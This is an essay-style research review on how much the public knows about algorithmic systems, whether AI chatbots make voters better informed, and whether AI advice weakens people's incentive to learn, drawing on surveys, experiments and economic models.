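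Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, started much of this research. They asked 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, to imagine that a friend had shared a story with all her friends, and to say whether it would appear in their own news feed. Twenty-five (62.5 per cent) thought it would, because they didn't know that Facebook hid some posts. When the researchers showed them the hidden posts, several realised they had wrongly assumed that a silent friend had left Facebook or wasn't very close to them.

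Of the 15 who knew about the filtering, 12 had noticed that they saw far more of some friends than of others, and only three had heard about the filtering from an outside source. The 15 used Facebook about 27 times a day on average, against seven for the rest, though a few very heavy users raised that average. All seven people who managed a Facebook page or group knew, probably because Facebook showed them how many people each of their posts had reached. How long people had been members made no noticeable difference. A sample of 40 people from one area can't show how common this knowledge was in the country, but the interviews do show how people find out.

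Larger surveys replaced the task with self-report. Gran, Booth and Bucher (2021), in *Kjennskap til algoritmer* ("Awareness of algorithms"), surveyed around 1,600 Norwegians in 2016 and again in 2018, asking how aware they were that algorithms choose recommendations, advertisements and other content online. The table gives the share who said they had no awareness at all.

| | 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
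| Everyone | 58.2% | 40.6% |
| Men | 53.0% | 33.5% |
| Women | 63.5% | 47.9% |
| Aged 15–29 | 36.8% | 26.8% |
| Aged 50 and over | 77.5% | 59.7% |
| School education only | 64.1% | 46.2% |
| Long university education | 35.7% | 23.9% |

Gran and colleagues concede that some respondents may have been boasting, but they assume that people boast about as much in one year as in another. If so, the fall is more trustworthy than the level. They suspect that the fall was related to the news. In spring 2018 the press heavily covered Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, and in May people began to see many requests for consent because of the EU's new privacy law. They could not test this explanation with the survey.

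*Algorithmic Knowledge Gaps* (Cotter and Reisdorf, 2020) used a January 2017 survey of 2,018 American internet users. Respondents rated how strongly six factors, such as their location and past searches, influence their search engine results. More educated people scored higher, but income made no significant difference. People who used search engines for many purposes, such as news, entertainment and finding a particular site, scored much higher than those who used them for only a few.

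All six factors do influence search results, so a respondent who answered "strong influence" every time got the top score. This is the reverse of the Dutch problem. It also casts some doubt on the result for use, because the researchers measured the range of uses with eight more rating questions. Someone who tends to choose high ratings would appear both knowledgeable and widely experienced. This tendency could explain some of the relationship between use and knowledge, but I doubt it explains all of it, since the relationship was nearly five times as strong as the one for education.

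By 2021 researchers had a standard scale for this kind of awareness, the Algorithmic Media Content Awareness (AMCA) scale. Brahim Zarouali and colleagues presented it in *Is this recommended by an algorithm?* (2021) and tested it for Facebook, YouTube and Netflix. It measures whether people are aware that algorithms filter content, that algorithms make decisions automatically, that users' behaviour affects recommendations, and that algorithms raise ethical problems such as bias. Respondents rate 13 statements from "not at all aware" to "completely aware", as Yasan Ak and Kamalı Arslantaş describe in *Psychometric Properties of the Turkish Version of the Algorithmic Media Content Awareness* (2024).

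Each question therefore gives away its own answer. The scale is statistically reliable (the Turkish version scored 0.90 out of 1 among about 400 students), but that only means that people answer its items consistently, which they can do while overstating what they know. One item states that algorithms do not require human judgments in deciding what to show, whereas the Dutch quiz counted it as a misconception to agree that algorithms are "completely independent, without human influence". The two are compatible, since people design a system that then makes each choice by itself, but a respondent answering quickly might not see that.

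Other researchers have since built tests with right and wrong answers, but they still don't agree on what a person should know. Gagrčin, Naab and Grub (2024) conclude in *Algorithmic media use and algorithm literacy* that the field lacks a cohesive framework.

### What the British have heard of

Almost all of this research concerns what people see online. The best evidence on public services comes from Britain, where the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports its late-2024 survey with The Alan Turing Institute. They drew a random sample from a randomly recruited standing panel, and 3,513 people took part, 62 per cent of those invited. An online-only survey would have missed most of the more than 200 people who answered by telephone, many of whom had few digital skills.

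The researchers asked whether people had heard of eight uses of AI. The figures for seven of them are:

| Use of AI | Had heard of it |
|---|---|
| Driverless cars | 93% |
| Facial recognition in policing | 90% |
| Large language models such as ChatGPT | 61% |
| Mental health chatbots | 25% |
| Robotic care assistants | 24% |
| Assessing whether someone will repay a loan | 24% |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | 18% |

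Hardly anyone in Britain had ridden in a driverless car in 2024, whereas lenders had been scoring borrowers by computer for decades. The awareness figures for loans and benefits had not risen noticeably since the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), a survey of over 4,000 adults in November 2022. Without questions about invented technologies, we can't tell how many of the 18 per cent were overstating their knowledge or thinking vaguely of government computers.

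People still had opinions about the software. In the 2025 report, 59 per cent said they were concerned about AI that assesses eligibility for benefits, up from 44 per cent two years earlier, and 47 per cent thought it would be beneficial. Since only 18 per cent had heard of it, at least 41 per cent of the public must have been concerned about something they had first heard of in the questionnaire. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that the two samples aren't strictly comparable, but concern rose 15 points without a clear rise in awareness, which suggests that people were mostly reporting how they felt about AI or the benefits system. Politicians who cite such a figure as the public's verdict on a particular system read too much into it.

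### Stakes, contact and education

If people learn what is useful to them, those with the most at stake should know the most. The British figures don't show whether they do, because they are averages over everyone. The public as a whole knows least about the uses that can leave someone without rent money or a mortgage, but the people affected could still know more than others. Just over 7 million people claimed Universal Credit in late 2024, or about 13 per cent of adults. In principle, every one of them could have heard of benefits software while only about 6 per cent of other people had, which would strongly support Downs. I don't believe this is the case, given how little the department tells claimants, but the average can't rule it out. The institutes have made their data public and included extra people on low incomes (1,319 in all), so anybody could check whether poorer respondents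 were more likely to have heard of the software.

The evidence supports Downs better among people who earn money from algorithms. Cotter and Reisdorf cite earlier interviews with online sellers and content creators, who learn how a platform ranks things by changing what they post and watching the results. These people have a private reason to learn, as RealPage's customers did, but learning is also easier for them than for most people because they can experiment repeatedly. A claimant can't submit the same claim five times with one detail changed to see which version the model flags.

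Frequent contact doesn't seem to teach people much by itself. In the American search survey, people who searched more often knew more, but the relationship almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for how many purposes people used search for. In another American survey, which used factual questions, Facebook and Twitter users were more likely than non-users to understand how advertisements work on Google, but Google users knew no more about them than people who didn't use Google (Nieman Lab, 2021). If people learned mainly by using a system, using Google should have been more strongly associated with this knowledge than using Facebook or Twitter. Perhaps people who use several platforms also read more about technology.

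Contact with an algorithmic system teaches people about it only if they can see what it did. Facebook users could compare one friend's posts with another's. Borrowers and claimants see a single result with nothing to compare it to, so they could deal with such a system for years and learn nothing about it. The British researchers did not ask people whether they had personal experience of AI in loan decisions, because they thought most would find it hard to say. This fits Friedman's radical ignorance, rather than a decision to remain ignorant or a lack of ability, because these people have no sign that there is a system to ask about.

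Education predicts knowledge nearly everywhere researchers have looked. The American, Norwegian and Dutch surveys found this link, and in the German survey more educated people were more likely to know the words "algorithm" and "artificial intelligence". Reporterzy.info describes a study that scored knowledge of personalised content from 0 to 1, in which some groups with higher education scored about 0.82 and people with vocational education about 0.67. Both explanations predict this pattern, so it doesn't help us choose between them. Schooling may let people understand things that others can't, or it may reduce the time they need to learn them, which in Downs's account makes learning more worthwhile.

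Data from Norway help distinguish rational ignorance from inability. Among people with only a school education, the share with no awareness fell by 18 points in two years. It fell by 12 points among those with long university degrees, which was not statistically significant in that smaller group. People's abilities didn't improve between 2016 and 2018, so many of the less educated had evidently been able to learn that algorithms choose what they see, and did so once they could pick it up from the news without effort, as Downs would have expected. However, about half of the 18-point fall was matched by a rise in the share describing their awareness as "low". Inability could still explain why more of them didn't get further, because learning how a system works takes much more skill than learning that it exists.

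Differences by age and sex are less consistent. Older people know less in all three countries, but in the American survey the effect of age disappeared once the researchers accounted for how widely people used search engines. Men reported more awareness than women in Norway and got more answers right in the Dutch quiz, but the American survey found no difference between the sexes. Men overstating their awareness may explain part of the Norwegian gap. This explains the Dutch gap less easily, though men could have scored higher there just by being more willing to answer "false". Eder and Sehl's *Being aware of algorithmic personalization?* surveyed 3,030 people in Germany, France and the UK and found that awareness of personalised news varied with political interest as well as age and gender. People may pick up some of this knowledge by following the news for pleasure, which would help explain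 the link with political interest.

### Who can change a system

None of these surveys tests whether people know who can change a system. When the Ada Lovelace Institute asked who should be responsible for making sure AI is used safely, 58 per cent said both an independent regulator and the companies should be. It also found that 65 per cent would be more comfortable with AI if they could appeal against its decisions. These answers show what people want, but not whether they know which regulators and appeals already exist.

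Two surveys from 2026 come a little closer. Minderoo's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026) found that only 9 per cent of Australians had heard of their country's AI Safety Institute, a few months after the government announced it. Minderoo was campaigning on the subject, and people who have heard of the institute may not know what it can do. Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* (2026) describes a survey of 1,279 adults that covers whether people understand their choices over health data, including how to opt out. This is the right kind of practical knowledge, but it concerns control over one's own records, and opting out doesn't change the system for other patients.

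A suitable question would be easy to write. It could describe the DWP's advances model in two sentences and list the official who decides a claim, the team that owns the model, the minister, the Public Accounts Committee, the courts and a regulator that doesn't exist. Respondents would say which of these could order the department to stop using the model, which could only recommend it, and which could do neither. People who said the committee could order it would be wrong, since the committee can only question officials and publish recommendations. But they would still know more that is useful to a claimant than someone who can explain a decision tree and has never heard of the committee.

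## Whether AI assistants make citizens better informed

A claimant who has never heard of the Public Accounts Committee can now ask a chatbot who checks the DWP's software and get an answer in seconds. Chatbots could close many of the knowledge gaps the surveys found, if people ask such questions and the answers are right.

### How many people ask about politics

A Pew survey of 5,119 people in February found that about half of American adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them every day (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). The share who use them was 49 per cent, up from 33 per cent in 2024, although Pew changed its question in between (Guskin and Schreier, 2026, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*). About four in ten adults use chatbots to search for information, and 13 per cent get news from them. Six in ten say they read the AI summaries above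 search results.

Far fewer people use chatbots for politics. In another Pew survey, 8 per cent of American adults said in October 2026 that they were using chatbots to find information about that year's elections (Van Green 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Lee (2026), in *AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다* ("The problem is missing answers more than wrong ones"), reports that the share was 11 per cent among people under 50 and 4 per cent among older people. Lee also reports that, of those who used chatbots this way, 76 per cent looked up candidates' positions, 71 per cent checked something they had read or heard elsewhere, and 40 per cent wanted suggestions on how to decide their vote. That last group is about 3 per cent of all adults.

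Broader questions produce higher figures. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), an April poll of 1,000 adults, about 56 per cent said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44 per cent do so at least occasionally. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,499 people in Britain just after the July 2024 election. Thirteen per cent of eligible voters had used a chatbot to research something relevant to their choice, but only 9 per cent named chatbots among their sources of political information over the previous four weeks, compared with 54 per cent for television.

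NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, who spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. Other voters told NPR they relied on chatbots for minor races that get little news coverage. A chatbot could be especially useful in those races, but only if someone has published the facts. When Johnson brought up immigration, ChatGPT responded that it had found little on one Senate candidate's views, and it did not attribute her party's position to her.

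### BallotBot and the official voter guide

Ash and colleagues tested their chatbot, BallotBot, against California's official voter guide in the weeks around the November 2024 election. They recruited 1,463 Californian voters online and assigned each a ballot measure on the minimum wage, rent control, or penalties for theft and drug crimes. A random half could consult the guide in digital form, and the rest could question BallotBot. The chatbot drew its answers from the same guide, so any difference between the groups came from the format, not the information.

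Participants answered five multiple-choice questions about their measure with the guide or the chatbot open on the same page, and earned 20 cents for each right answer. Two questions were basic, with answers near the start of the guide, and three were in-depth and required further reading. The BallotBot figures in the table are the guide group's average plus the researchers' estimated effect.

| | Official guide | BallotBot |
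|---|---|---|
| Right answers, basic questions | 82% | 81% |
| Right answers, in-depth questions | 76% | 89% |
| Time per basic question | 53 seconds | 58 seconds |
| Time per in-depth question | 68 seconds | 61 seconds |
| Right answers about a week later, with no help | 66% | 66% |
| Said they voted on the measure | 85% | 84% |

BallotBot users got 18 per cent more of the in-depth questions right and took about 10 per cent less time. The time saving is uncertain, because it shrank to about 4 per cent and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers analysed the logarithm of the time, which gives less weight to a few very slow answers. On basic questions, people were no more accurate with the chatbot and took slightly longer, probably because the answer was already near the top of the guide.

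In about 35 per cent of their exchanges with BallotBot, participants pasted in the survey's question. Their scores therefore partly measure how well the chatbot answered rather than what they learned. This would help explain why the advantage had disappeared about a week later, when 1,169 participants took another quiz without either tool. The two groups also gave equally good reasons for how they meant to vote, as scored by a language model.

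BallotBot users were about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer to an in-depth question. Ash and colleagues conclude that the chatbot helped people judge their own performance. But BallotBot users also gave fewer than half as many wrong answers, which may explain the whole difference.

The researchers also measured how much effort people expected another question to take. Each participant named the lowest payment they would accept to answer one more, and a computer drew a random price between zero and one dollar. Anyone who had asked for more than that price skipped the question, and everyone else answered it for the amount they had asked for. In the usual version of this method, participants receive the random price instead, so nobody can gain by overstating their minimum. The change probably raised the bids in both groups. People with the guide asked for about 45 cents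 on average, or roughly 26 dollars an hour at the speed they had been working.

BallotBot did not lower the average bid. Among participants who had seen their quiz score, it lowered bids by about 6 cents for those who had known little about the measure beforehand and by about 12 cents for those who had not been to college. Ash and colleagues suggest that people need to see how well they did with the chatbot before they realise it makes the work easier. That is plausible, but effects that appear only in some subgroups are often due to chance, and the group without college had only 123 people.

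Before the quiz, participants wrote down questions of their own whose answers would help them decide how to vote. When they could later look for the answers without pay, BallotBot users spent 44 seconds doing so and guide users spent 25. The extra time may show greater interest, but the two groups were equally likely to say they had found an answer, so some of it may have been spent typing questions and reading replies.

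BallotBot had no clear effect on turnout or on how people voted. Its users were about 9 percentage points more likely to say they had voted for the rent and crime measures, but fewer than 250 people responded about each measure, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The chatbot ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024, and failed to answer about 11 per cent of the queries. A current model would almost certainly do better in the first quiz. It is less clear that it would help people remember more a week later, since people forget right answers too.

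### Chatbots and search engines

Few people would look for an answer in a 144-page guide if they could search the web, so a search engine is a tougher comparison. Luettgau and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared AI assistants with a search engine in a trial of 1,147 British residents. Each person researched two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Some used a search engine, and others used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral. Before and after their research, they rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about all four topics.

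People came to believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones on the topics they had researched, by almost the same amount whether they used a chatbot or search. Chatbot users took 17.9 minutes on average, and search users took 19.8. In a second trial, with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to argue for one side or to support whatever the user already believed. Participants' beliefs in true and false statements changed about as much as with the ordinary version. This is reassuring, but the sessions were short, and someone who discusses politics with a flattering chatbot every evening might be affected more.

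Taylor and Richey report similar results in *AI chatbots and political learning*, from two nationally representative American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People with ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, but not substantially more than people with Google. However, the ChatGPT users understood the material they had researched better than the Google users did.

A saving of two minutes in twenty is far smaller than that of the man in Baltimore, who cut his research from about 20 hours to one. He was comparing every candidate on a long ballot, which is tedious to do with a search engine, and he had a newer model. Luettgau and colleagues point out that they did not test the newest chatbots, which can search the web. Many search engines now put an AI summary above the results, and the two tools are becoming harder to tell apart.

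In *Learning Through Dialogue*, Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (2026) studied who learns most from these conversations. They analysed 397 conversations that 152 people had with a chatbot about American or Indian politics. The chatbot ran on Meta's Llama 3.1, and the researchers told it to act as a tutor and not supply the final answers. Participants answered questions about the issue before and after, and rated how confident they were in their understanding.

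People gained more confidence when explanations made up more of what the chatbot wrote, but they did not gain more knowledge, and if anything the estimate for knowledge was slightly negative. Longer conversations went with larger gains in knowledge only among people whose messages showed more reflection, or who already felt able to understand politics and take part in it. The study had no comparison group without the chatbot and did not vary the length of conversations at random, so it can't show that talking longer caused anyone to learn. People who were learning a lot may have kept talking for that reason.

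### How often the answers are wrong

*AI and Elections*, by the American non-profit States United, reports two rounds of tests of ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries on routine questions, such as how to register to vote and who was running. In autumn 2025, 8.2 per cent of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9 per cent of Google's contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, none of the 402 responses did. The second round covered three states instead of six, and at least 79 of its responses were only lists of links, because Google had stopped writing summaries for many election questions. Even so, ChatGPT's improvement looks real.

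ChatGPT's answers were still often incomplete. When asked who was running for governor, it omitted at least one declared candidate in 88.9 per cent of its answers. Only 39.4 per cent of all its answers mentioned the state's official election website, where a voter could have checked. Omissions are harder to notice than errors. A voter who sees six candidates listed has no reason to suspect that there are nine, so she can remain radically ignorant of the other three.

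de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, used a stricter standard for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. In June 2026 they asked the free default versions of six models 15 practical questions about voting in each of ten states. An answer passed only if it was accurate, current and complete enough that a voter who followed it would not miss a deadline or a required step. The Spanish figures for Grok, Sonnet and Gemini follow from the drops and thresholds that they report.

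| Model | Answers that passed, English | Answers that passed, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% | 60–64% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66% | about 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% | about 50% |
| V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 64% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |

Of the English answers, 29 per cent failed. Most of these were incomplete, while about 6 per cent of all answers were out of date and another 6 per cent were wrong. Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for election day. The models handled false claims about election fraud much better, and none endorsed them in more than 4 per cent of its answers. The researchers chose states whose rules had recently changed or were in dispute, and asked each question only once per model and language. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the gap between English and Spanish is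 much too large to dismiss for these reasons.

Forum AI reported the worst results. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, and nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections had at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Questions about political news are harder than questions about registration deadlines. Long answers also do worse on this measure, because a single error counts against the whole answer. If an answer makes 22 separate claims and each has a 98 per cent chance of being right, the answer has a 36 per cent chance of containing an error.

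Whether chatbots leave voters worse informed depends on what people would otherwise have read or believed, which an error rate doesn't measure. Luettgau and colleagues compared chatbots running older models with search and found the chatbots no worse. But they tested national issues that thousands of web pages discuss. There may be only one official page on a county's rules for postal votes or a government department's software, and a chatbot that misses it has few other sources.

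### Who wants the information

The political scientist Markus Prior, who co-authored the experiment that paid people for right answers, has studied what happened the last time political information became much more plentiful. When most American homes received only a few television channels, those channels all showed the news at about the same time, so many people who would have preferred a comedy watched the news and learned something. Cable television and the internet then let them choose something else, and let people who liked news watch it all day.

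Prior surveyed 2,358 Americans for a 2005 article and developed its argument in his 2007 book *Post-Broadcast Democracy*. Among people with cable and internet access, those who preferred news knew much more about politics than those who preferred entertainment, but this preference made little difference among people with neither. He concluded that people interested in news had gained roughly as much knowledge as the uninterested had lost, so the average hardly changed while the gap widened. People who bought cable may have differed in other ways, but his explanation fits the long stagnation in political knowledge.

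However, Ash and colleagues cite the economist Matthew Gentzkow, who found in 2006 that the introduction of television had earlier lowered political knowledge and turnout in the United States. A new medium can replace a better source, even if people who prefer entertainment later learn something from it.

Making information quicker to get helps only people who think it is worth the time it still takes. Suppose a chatbot cuts the time needed to understand a ballot measure from an hour to six minutes, which is 2 dollars' worth of time for someone who values an hour at 20 dollars. A woman who values understanding the measure at 30 dollars would have read about it anyway, and can now study several measures in the same hour. Her neighbour, who values it at 5 dollars, starts to read. Her brother, who values it at 10 cents, still doesn't, and a friend who finds politics upsetting would refuse even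 if it took no time at all. Average knowledge rises, but the gap between the woman and her brother also grows.

A selfish voter's demand for political information has to come almost entirely from enjoyment, duty or private need. Most Americans who don't use chatbots seem to lack interest rather than ability. Gottfried and colleagues found that six in ten of these non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, and fewer than a third gave not knowing how to use them.

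The BallotBot study gave people a reason to seek information by paying them and putting the questions in front of them. Under those conditions, the chatbot may have helped less knowledgeable people most, since it was their bids that fell. After the survey, participants could click through to the other two measures without pay. About 12 per cent of BallotBot users did so, compared with 7 per cent of guide users, which suggests the easier tool attracted a few more people. But in the following week, when everyone could go back to their tool, only 14 per cent of the BallotBot group and 13 per cent of the guide group did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

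About 51 per cent of those who returned to BallotBot regularly used traditional news media, compared with 39 per cent of those who did not return. Returning users also scored about 9 percentage points higher on the second quiz, though perhaps only because they were more interested to begin with. On a very small scale, this is the pattern one would expect from Prior's work. The Pew figures are weak evidence of it too, because the 71 per cent who asked a chatbot to check a claim must have first come across the claim elsewhere.

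Other evidence is more encouraging. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) argues that chatbots are more likely to reach people who lack political information than voting advice applications, which compare a voter's views with the parties' positions. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), which tested such a chatbot, people with moderately high political interest were more likely to report large gains in knowledge than people with the highest interest, who may have had less left to learn. However, participants estimated their own gains, and all of them had agreed to take part in a study about politics.

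Chatbots may also matter more where people want political information but can't easily get it. Of the conversations Zu analysed, 4.0 per cent were political in authoritarian countries and 3.1 per cent in democracies. The share was highest in Sub-Saharan Africa, at 5.8 per cent. Zu suggests that people there may be turning to AI because other sources are scarce, censored or distrusted. The few people with access to these services may also have been unusually political.

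Television news reached uninterested viewers because it was already on when they sat down, whereas a chatbot mostly responds to what its user types. Someone can use one every day for recipes and homework without seeing anything about an election. Questions about a private problem may lead people to political knowledge more often than those uses do. A claimant who asks why the DWP refused her advance wants her money, but a good answer might mention that software could have selected her request for review. She would then learn about the advances model without having known to ask about it. Auditors could test whether chatbots include such facts unprompted as easily as they test for a correct registration deadline.

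## Whether AI assistants weaken the incentive to learn

A chatbot that tells a refused claimant about the advances model also gives her less reason to look further. If she reads only to make a better decision, and the chatbot's advice has already improved that decision, further reading will help her less. Usually she saves effort and decides at least as well. Economists have worked out when she decides worse, and when the effort she saves leaves other people knowing less.

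### When good advice stops a useful inquiry

Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model a person who receives advice from an AI system, chooses how much to investigate for herself, and then acts. She knows how reliable the advice is and makes no mistakes in reasoning. Investigating takes more effort the more it reduces her uncertainty. Chen and colleagues judge the advice by the average quality of her final decision, not by her effort, because the decision often affects other people who never see how much work she put into it.

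When there are only two possibilities, advice never lowers that average. Suppose a benefits model is either biased or sound, and a citizen would read until she was 90 per cent sure which. If advice makes her 70 per cent sure, she reads on until she reaches 90. If it makes her 95 per cent sure, she stops, but she knows more than she would have learned by reading alone.

The average can fall when there are three possibilities. In Chen and colleagues' example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient, and not treating always has a value of zero. The last two columns of the table follow from their solution.

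| Patient's condition | Chance | Value of treating | Treated without AI | Treated with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, and treatment helps a little | 30% | 1 | 44% | 0% |
| Treatment would do harm | 60% | −3 | 1% | 0% |
| Severe, and treatment helps a lot | 10% | 3 | 86% | 100% |

Without AI, the doctor runs some tests, though not enough to be certain. Her decisions are worth 0.364 on average, and subtracting 0.244 for the burden of testing leaves 0.120. With an AI system, she learns for certain whether the patient has a severe case. If so, she treats at once. If not, treatment is twice as likely to harm as to help, and further tests could at best reveal a mild case worth 1. Testing is no longer worthwhile, so she sends the patient home. Her decisions are now worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.300, almost 18 per cent less than before.

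The doctor is still better off, because she no longer spends anything on tests and keeps the whole 0.300. Testing was worthwhile because she might find a severe case, and she also caught many of the mild ones. Once the AI has found the severe cases, the mild ones alone don't justify testing.

A citizen can face the same problem when deciding whether to support suspending a fraud model. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the model is seriously biased, in which case suspending it would do a lot of good. There is a 30 per cent chance that it has a lesser fault, such as long delays after a flag, and a 60 per cent chance that it works well and suspending it would mostly help fraudsters. On her own, she would read some audits and sometimes discover the lesser fault. Instead, she asks an assistant whether the model is seriously biased, gets a correct "no", and stops reading. There is still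 a one in three chance that the model has the lesser fault, but she now opposes suspension every time. Unlike the doctor, who sees her patients again, she will never meet the claimants who are harmed by her mistake.

Reminding her of the remaining risk wouldn't change her mind, because in the model she already knows the odds. She needs an assistant that can also detect the lesser fault. Advice that revealed everything would lead to the best possible decision, so as advice becomes more informative, decisions can first get worse and then better. Advice isn't always harmful when there are three possibilities. If the task is just to sort cases into three categories, advice never makes decisions worse on average under the example's measure of effort. With four categories it can, because a person may shift her attention towards a common but unimportant one.

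### When one person's learning informs others

AI advice may reduce what people know later, even if it improves every decision today. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) distinguishes general knowledge, such as how benefit appeals work, from knowledge of one's own case, such as which payslip is missing. The same effort produces both. A claimant who works out why the department refused her gets her money and may also write a forum post that helps the next person. She gains nothing from the post, so she ignores its value to others when she decides how hard to try.

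An AI system that gives her accurate advice about her own case therefore reduces her effort, and less new general knowledge reaches everyone else. The stock of it changes from one period to the next according to

1 / X′ = 1 / (X + λ × I × e) + Σ²

X is the stock of general knowledge now, and X′ is the stock in the next period. e is each person's effort, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, and λ is how much a unit of effort adds. Σ² measures how fast the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete, as when an agency retrains its model. The AI's accuracy isn't in the equation and affects X′ only by changing e. Effort also falls when X falls, because facts about a person's own case are useless to her if she doesn't understand the system behind them, so a decline in knowledge can cause further decline.

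How much AI reduces general knowledge depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which people change their effort when the reward for it changes by 1 per cent. Acemoglu and colleagues find that when this elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI lowers the stock of general knowledge, but the stock settles at a positive level. When the elasticity is above 4, the stock can fall to zero if it starts too low, and once the AI passes a certain accuracy, the stock falls to zero from any starting level. They call this fall to zero knowledge collapse.

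The dividing line depends on how much people's effort falls when little knowledge is left. If a small stock of knowledge halves, maintaining it takes only a quarter of the effort. With an elasticity of 2, people supply half as much effort as before, which is more than enough, so the stock recovers. With an elasticity of 6, they supply an eighth, so the stock keeps shrinking.

An elasticity of 4 is very high. It means a 10 per cent cut in the reward reduces people's effort by about a third. Estimates of how working hours respond to wages are usually below 1, though it is much easier to stop reading about a benefits agency than to give up shifts. Acemoglu and colleagues find that even when the elasticity is lower, under a mild technical condition, more accurate advice leaves people worse off in the long run once accuracy passes a certain level.

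### What the model assumes

This result comes from assuming that advice about one's own case has no value without general knowledge, that contributors get no reward for what they add to the shared stock of general knowledge, and, in the main version, that AI adds nothing to that stock. Acemoglu and colleagues relax the last assumption in two extensions. If AI also helps people pool what they know, the main results still hold as long as this help doesn't grow too quickly as AI advice becomes more accurate. If AI produces general knowledge of its own, the stock can no longer reach zero, but more accurate personal advice still lowers it.

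Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is alike. Each generation makes one choice about effort and then disappears, so nobody spends decades building judgement or works mainly to pass knowledge on. Robbins compares the missing people to grandmothers, who in every human population that anthropologists have studied remain productive long after they stop having children and put much of their effort into their descendants. Such experienced people aren't working for the reward that AI takes away. Even a few of them would keep adding some general knowledge, which would prevent the collapse to zero for the same reason that knowledge from AI does.

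Robbins is right about the mathematics, but a steady inflow only sets a minimum, and the stock still falls towards it as advice improves. People also need routine cases to gain experience. A welfare adviser who can spot an unlawful refusal at a glance learned to do so by handling hundreds of ordinary ones. If her successors hand those to an AI assistant, there may be nobody with her skill in thirty years.

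Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that nobody has measured the elasticity the collapse depends on. They expect it to vary widely between fields, since licences, legal liability and reputation keep doctors and lawyers studying no matter what a machine can do. They also doubt that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, and cite AlphaFold, whose protein structure predictions any biologist can use. An assistant might also increase what people share, by turning a one-off solution into a clear public explanation in a minute.

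The best evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms. Kallel and El Louadi caution that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats, in which case people are learning as much as before. But a private chat doesn't help the next programmer with the same problem unless its contents are used to train a later AI model.

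Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could make AI advice less precise, first suppressing it until general knowledge recovers and then capping its accuracy. Companies would probably refuse to sell a worse product, and voters would probably dislike the policy. Their model also supports a much easier remedy, which is to help people pool what they learn. For example, a charity could publish anonymised refusals of benefit claims and the arguments that overturned them.

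### What people can do once the AI is gone

Both models assume that people put in less effort when advice is good. Psychologists call handing part of a mental task to a tool or another person cognitive offloading, and many have studied whether it makes people lose skills. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research for policymakers, describes this work as nascent. Since then, researchers have run more randomised experiments, which can distinguish the effects of using AI from mere correlations.

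In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online participants a series of fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the solutions, so they could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reviews a similar test of programmers. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it with or without AI. The undergraduates' figure in the AI column is the average for the group without AI plus the estimated effect of AI.

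| Participants and task | Reported by | Unaided score, AI allowed earlier | Unaided score, no AI earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 305 adults, fractions | Liu and colleagues | 57% | 74% |
| 585 adults, fractions, improved design | Liu and colleagues | 71% | 77% |
| 52 programmers, new software library | Riva and colleagues | about 50% | about 67% |
| 211 undergraduates, same day | Contractor and Reyes | 63.5% | 56.3% |
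| Undergraduates, a week later | Contractor and Reyes | 53.9% | 50.0% |

The gap in the first row is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants could pass that test only with AI. This removed 43 people from the group without AI but only six from the group with it. The second experiment screened everyone before introducing the AI, and the gap was six percentage points instead of 17. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, also found that people did worse once the AI was removed.

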